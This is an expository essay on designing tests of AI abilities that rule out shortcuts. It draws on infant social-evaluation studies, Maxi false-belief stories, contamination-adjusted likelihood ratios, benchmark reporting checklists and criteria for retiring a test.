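Psychologists who study babies have long worked this way, because babies can't explain their choices. One of their disputes shows how hard it is to write an item that makes a shortcut fail without also interfering with the mechanism.

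### The helper, the hinderer and the bouncing climber

In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants aged 6 and 10 months a wooden "climber" with googly eyes that tried to get up a steep hill and kept sliding back. In some scenes a helper pushed it to the top, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants were offered both characters, most reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties. They had already ruled out one shortcut, that infants simply like upward movement, by replacing the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Infants then showed no preference between the character that pushed the block up and the one that pushed it down.

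Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed another possible shortcut. The climber bounced after the helper pushed it to the top, but never bounced in the hinderer's scenes. Infants might prefer whichever character they had seen alongside the bouncing. This explanation and social evaluation both predict a preference for the helper in the original scenes, so the researchers made new scenes that varied when the climber bounced.

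| Climber bounces | Prediction if infants judge the characters | Prediction if infants like the bouncing | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| After help | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| After hindrance | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| After both | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

The infants' choices followed the bouncing in all three conditions. But Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, pointed out that the new scenes differed from the originals in more than the bouncing. The original climber had eyes that always pointed uphill, and it slowed down as it climbed, as if struggling. The new climber had loose pupils that often pointed downhill, and it moved at a steady speed. Infants who couldn't tell that the climber wanted to reach the top would have had no helping or hindering to judge.

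Hamlin showed the two groups' videos to new infants, using only scenes in which the climber bounced after help. If infants just like bouncing, they should prefer the helper in both sets. But 20 of 24 chose the helper after the original videos, and only 9 of 24 did after Scarf and colleagues' videos. A second experiment separated the two cues, with an uphill gaze and no bouncing in one condition, and bouncing without a fixed gaze in the other. Hamlin concluded that the two experiments together supported the social explanation.

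The effect itself is now in doubt. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a much larger replication, published in 2024, in which 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* still describes a large body of evidence that infants prefer helpers, including studies with other scenes, such as a puppet returning a dropped ball.

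Changing a test for a language model can also hide information the mechanism needs, as Hamlin argued Scarf and colleagues had done in their test for babies. It is also worth repeating a result before arguing about its cause, and repeating it is much easier with a model than with babies.

### Four stories and five ways to answer them

The same approach works for the Maxi story. The first step is to name the mechanism, which here is keeping track of where Maxi believes the chocolate is. The next is to list other ways of answering and work out which answer each would produce. The table does this for four stories. In each, the chocolate starts in the cupboard, Maxi's mother moves it to the drawer, and the question is where Maxi will look.

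| Way of answering | Maxi is away | He watches her move it | He watches her, but leaves before she moves it | He is away, but his sister tells him about the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks his belief | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Drawer |
| Names the first hiding place | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Names the real location | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Says "drawer" if the story says he watches | Cupboard | Drawer | Drawer | Cupboard |
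| Names the place where he last saw it | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard |

Every row is different, so a system's pattern of answers shows which rule it is likely to be using. The average score is less informative, because the first three shortcuts each get two of the four stories right, as would guessing on average. The last shortcut gets three right, and without the story about the sister, its answers would be identical to those from belief tracking.

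A model may also fail because a story is hard to follow. The third story helps to check for this, because it is about as long as the second and also has Maxi watching. A model that always names the first hiding place will get the second story wrong and the third right, whereas a confused model should make mistakes on both. It would also help to ask control questions, such as whether Maxi saw his mother move the chocolate, and to test adults on the same stories.

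Researchers should write down in advance which patterns of answers, over how many runs, will count as evidence for each explanation. Otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss an unwelcome answer as confusion and accept an equally odd one that suits them.

### What a pass is worth before and after publication

Suppose, for illustration, that systems that track beliefs pass the second story 90% of the time and systems that rely on shortcuts pass it 15% of the time. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the probability of belief tracking from 50% to 86%.

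Now suppose that the researchers publish the story, and that later training corpora cover 80% of stories like it. Assume, as in the toy model, that a system without the mechanism passes a covered story as often as a system with it. Its overall pass rate becomes

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 15% = 75%.

The ratio falls to 90 ÷ 75 = 1.2, and a pass now raises the probability only from 50% to 55%. The story still contradicts the old shortcut, but models have had the chance to learn a new one.

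Writing ten versions of an item with different names and objects would add little, even before the versions are published, because they share a shortcut, like the ten items in the toy model. Suppose the 15% pass rate comes from one in six systems without the mechanism using a rule such as "drawer if he watches" and passing 90% of the versions, while the other five always fail. The ratio for passing all ten versions is then 6, the same as for passing one.

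The extra versions help exclude luck and measure how reliable a model is. To exclude more shortcuts, researchers need stories on which different rules give wrong answers. Three kinds of story, each with a ratio of 6 and each solvable by a different, unrelated rule, would have a combined ratio of 216 and raise the probability from 50% to over 99%. If one widely copied paper published all three, a corpus would tend to cover all of them or none, and an 80% chance of coverage would reduce the combined ratio to about 1.25.

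### A control for each rival explanation

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* sets out the most systematic version of this procedure. According to the paper, a state that researchers produce in a machine, such as apparent anxiety, can be evidence about a process in people only if they show that the machine's history caused the state, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that it fits one theory of that process better than competing theories. For the second requirement, the paper pairs each rival explanation with a control that would rule it out. The table gives some of the pairs.

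| Rival explanation | Result that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| The model's response is what its training text predicts | Other developers' models fail to forecast the response |
| The model is playing a character it learned from text | A copy told to play that character doesn't show the change |
| The answer format produced the score | The change remains when researchers reorder the options and leave out refusals |
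| The model has read the test items | Reworded or new items give the same result |
| An intervention damaged the model in general | Its unrelated abilities are intact |

For states that come from further training, researchers can use a different control and put the training material in the prompt of a copy of the model that has not had that training. If the copy shows the change too, having the material in the prompt was enough to produce it.

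The paper applied the forecasting control to the anxiety experiment, in which GPT-4 answered a 20-item questionnaire. GPT-4's score rose after it read about a traumatic event such as a car accident, and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes in a person reading the same texts, so GPT-4's scores could reflect either an anxiety-like state or a continuation of the text. When the researchers repeated the experiment on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation text than any forecast had predicted. The paper treats this as a reason to examine that model's internals, not as evidence that it was anxious. Its procedure also requires researchers to decide beforehand how close a forecast must be to count as correct.

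Some controls in the table are hard to apply to tests like the Maxi story. A successful forecast is weak evidence when the question has a right answer, because a system that tracks beliefs should also give the answer that people give. The control for published items is too weak by itself, because a shortcut may also work on the new items.

The third requirement often takes the most ingenuity, as research on learned helplessness shows. In early experiments, dogs that had received shocks they couldn't stop later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another was that passivity is the normal response to long shocks, and that animals learn to suppress this response when they can end the shocks. For decades, both theories fitted the behavioural experiments. Researchers then let rats end shocks by turning a wheel,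 while silencing a brain region that, according to the second theory, was needed to suppress passivity. A day later, those rats were as passive as rats that had never had control over the shocks, as the second theory predicted.

Few studies of machines have used items on which shortcut and mechanism disagree. The paper audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text ran a test that ruled out the training text as the explanation. Three compared a theory with its rivals, including one by the paper's own authors, but none of the three was conclusive. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the studies, and GPT-6 Astra independently put 41 of the 43 in the same class.

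### What a benchmark report should contain

Readers can judge a benchmark this way only if its developers report enough about it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but only 53.4% gave evidence that it did so. Only 32.4% compared models with people, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In 12.3%, the developers took all the items from data that was easy to obtain. These percentages are approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

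Convenient items can bias a test in ways its users don't notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers.

The checklist by Bean and colleagues has eight parts. Developers should define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative items, explain any reuse of older data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. To prepare for contamination, they should test for it, keep some items back and check whether common training corpora contain the source material or anything similar. When they analyse errors, they should check whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability. This analysis would be more informative if developers also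 listed the likely shortcuts and the errors each would cause before testing any models, as in the table of Maxi stories.

*Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page form that addresses a different omission. Its four parts record the theory of the ability, which components of it the test uses, how the task and scoring work, and what a score can support. In one worked example, an empathy test, a model reads about someone's situation and picks an emotion label. Under the theory on the card, empathy also includes sharing feelings, telling one's own feelings from another person's, and regulating emotion, so a high score supports only a claim about taking another person's perspective. A card for the Maxi story would record that it tests reasoning about beliefs, not understanding of emotions.

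The card helps prevent broad claims based on narrow tests, but it doesn't require developers to anticipate every unintended way of passing. A false-belief benchmark could therefore have a complete card that never mentions the first-hiding-place rule. The list of rival explanations has to go in a separate part of the report.

The report should also state what is known about the test's exposure: when each type of item first appeared, which corpora researchers have searched, whether they searched by wording or meaning, how many near-copies they found, and whether anyone has released a generator or training set for the same kind of item. For a closed model, exposure may be unknown, and saying so is more useful than reporting that a word-matching filter found nothing.

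### When to retire a test

The checklist has no rule for retiring a benchmark. A better criterion than a high score is how often systems without the mechanism would pass. A high score is a poor reason to retire a benchmark because models may be using the mechanism to pass. The next table extends the invented example of the story in which Maxi watches the move.

| Share of such stories covered | Likelihood ratio of a pass | How many times likelier a failure is without the mechanism |
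|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 3 | 7 |
| 40% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Developers could announce at publication that they will stop counting passes as evidence once the estimated ratio falls below 2, which happens here at 40% coverage. Failures would still be informative, so the story could still be used as a screening test. Passes by models that finished training before the story became public would also still count as evidence.

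Coverage is difficult to estimate for closed models. Test developers can keep a second set of items secret and check that people find both sets equally hard. If newer models start doing much better on the public set than on the secret one, the public items have probably leaked. This comparison won't detect a rule that works on both sets. To look for one, researchers can take a small model that fails the stories, train it on the published set and test it on the secret set. A large improvement could mean that the model learned either a shortcut or the mechanism, but it would show that practice on this type of item can produce passes. The developers should then stop counting passes by models that may have had such practice until they have a new type of item that separates the two explanations.

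### Predicting success from an item's demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate how much an item demands of each of many abilities and use the ratings to predict whether a model will solve it, rather than looking for items that defeat particular shortcuts.

They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how long the task takes and how atypical it is, meaning how unlikely it is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests. A separate score shows how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of these items its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

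A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would solve half of the items, counting only items that place no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. Adding more hard items to the test would lower the model's average score but should barely change this figure.

For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would solve it. The table shows how often this program and two other methods assigned a higher probability of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 0.50. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

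| Prediction based on | Tasks like those in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings of the questions | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings have the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, where a method that has learned quirks of the old ones should do worst. However, accuracy fell most for reasoning models. For o1, the strongest model in the study, it dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Results for modelling other minds are especially uncertain, because only about 300 items counted towards that scale.

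Someone deciding whether to use a model for a particular job may only need good predictions of when it will succeed. Those predictions are not enough to show that the model has a mechanism, because a reliable shortcut also makes success predictable. The atypicality scale doesn't solve this problem. It can help predict that a model will do better on familiar items, but the rating is GPT-4o's estimate of how common an item is, not the result of searching the model's training data.

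The standard Maxi story and the one in which he watches the move would probably get similar ratings, though the second might score somewhat higher for atypicality. The ratings would therefore predict similar success on both, but a model that always names the first hiding place would pass the standard story and fail the other. Researchers could combine the two methods by using the scales to match pairs of items for difficulty, then looking for differences in success that the ratings don't predict.

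### Rivals that nobody has listed

A sceptic can object that no list of rival explanations is ever complete. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had checked whether infants simply liked upward movement, but overlooked the bouncing. The Maxi battery has the same weakness, because a model could answer all four stories correctly by using the rule "name the place that Maxi last saw or heard about".

The objection limits how much any battery can prove. Let u be the share of systems without the mechanism that use an unlisted rule and pass the whole battery as often as systems with the mechanism. The likelihood ratio of passing everything is then at most 1 ÷ u. If u is 5%, the limit is 20, and a complete pass can raise the probability of the mechanism from 50% to at most about 95%. Adding more items aimed at the listed rules won't raise that limit. Somebody has to think of the missing rule and write an item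 that defeats it, such as a story in which Maxi's sister tells him the chocolate has moved but he knows she is joking.

A test's validity is always relative to the rival explanations that researchers have excluded so far. When forecasting models miss a change, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* treats extrapolation from text as excluded only relative to those models, since a better forecaster might have predicted the change. A report on the Maxi battery should likewise list the rules that have been excluded instead of simply stating that the model has theory of mind.

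Some claims are still stronger than others. A rule that researchers haven't listed must fit all the results so far, and as the stories become more varied, it must take account of more of what Maxi sees, hears and trusts. At some point, it may be reasonable to call the rule a form of belief tracking. But a language model can learn a large collection of narrow rules, so researchers shouldn't rule out a shortcut just because it would have to be complicated.

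A test's builders are also not the best people to list its shortcuts. Scarf and colleagues found the bouncing because they doubted the original conclusion, and Hamlin found the problem with the climber's gaze because she doubted Scarf and colleagues' conclusion. Mitchell notes that such exchanges are common in psychology and rare in AI evaluation. Before publication, benchmark developers could ask a sceptic to name a shortcut that would pass their test, then add an item on which that shortcut fails.
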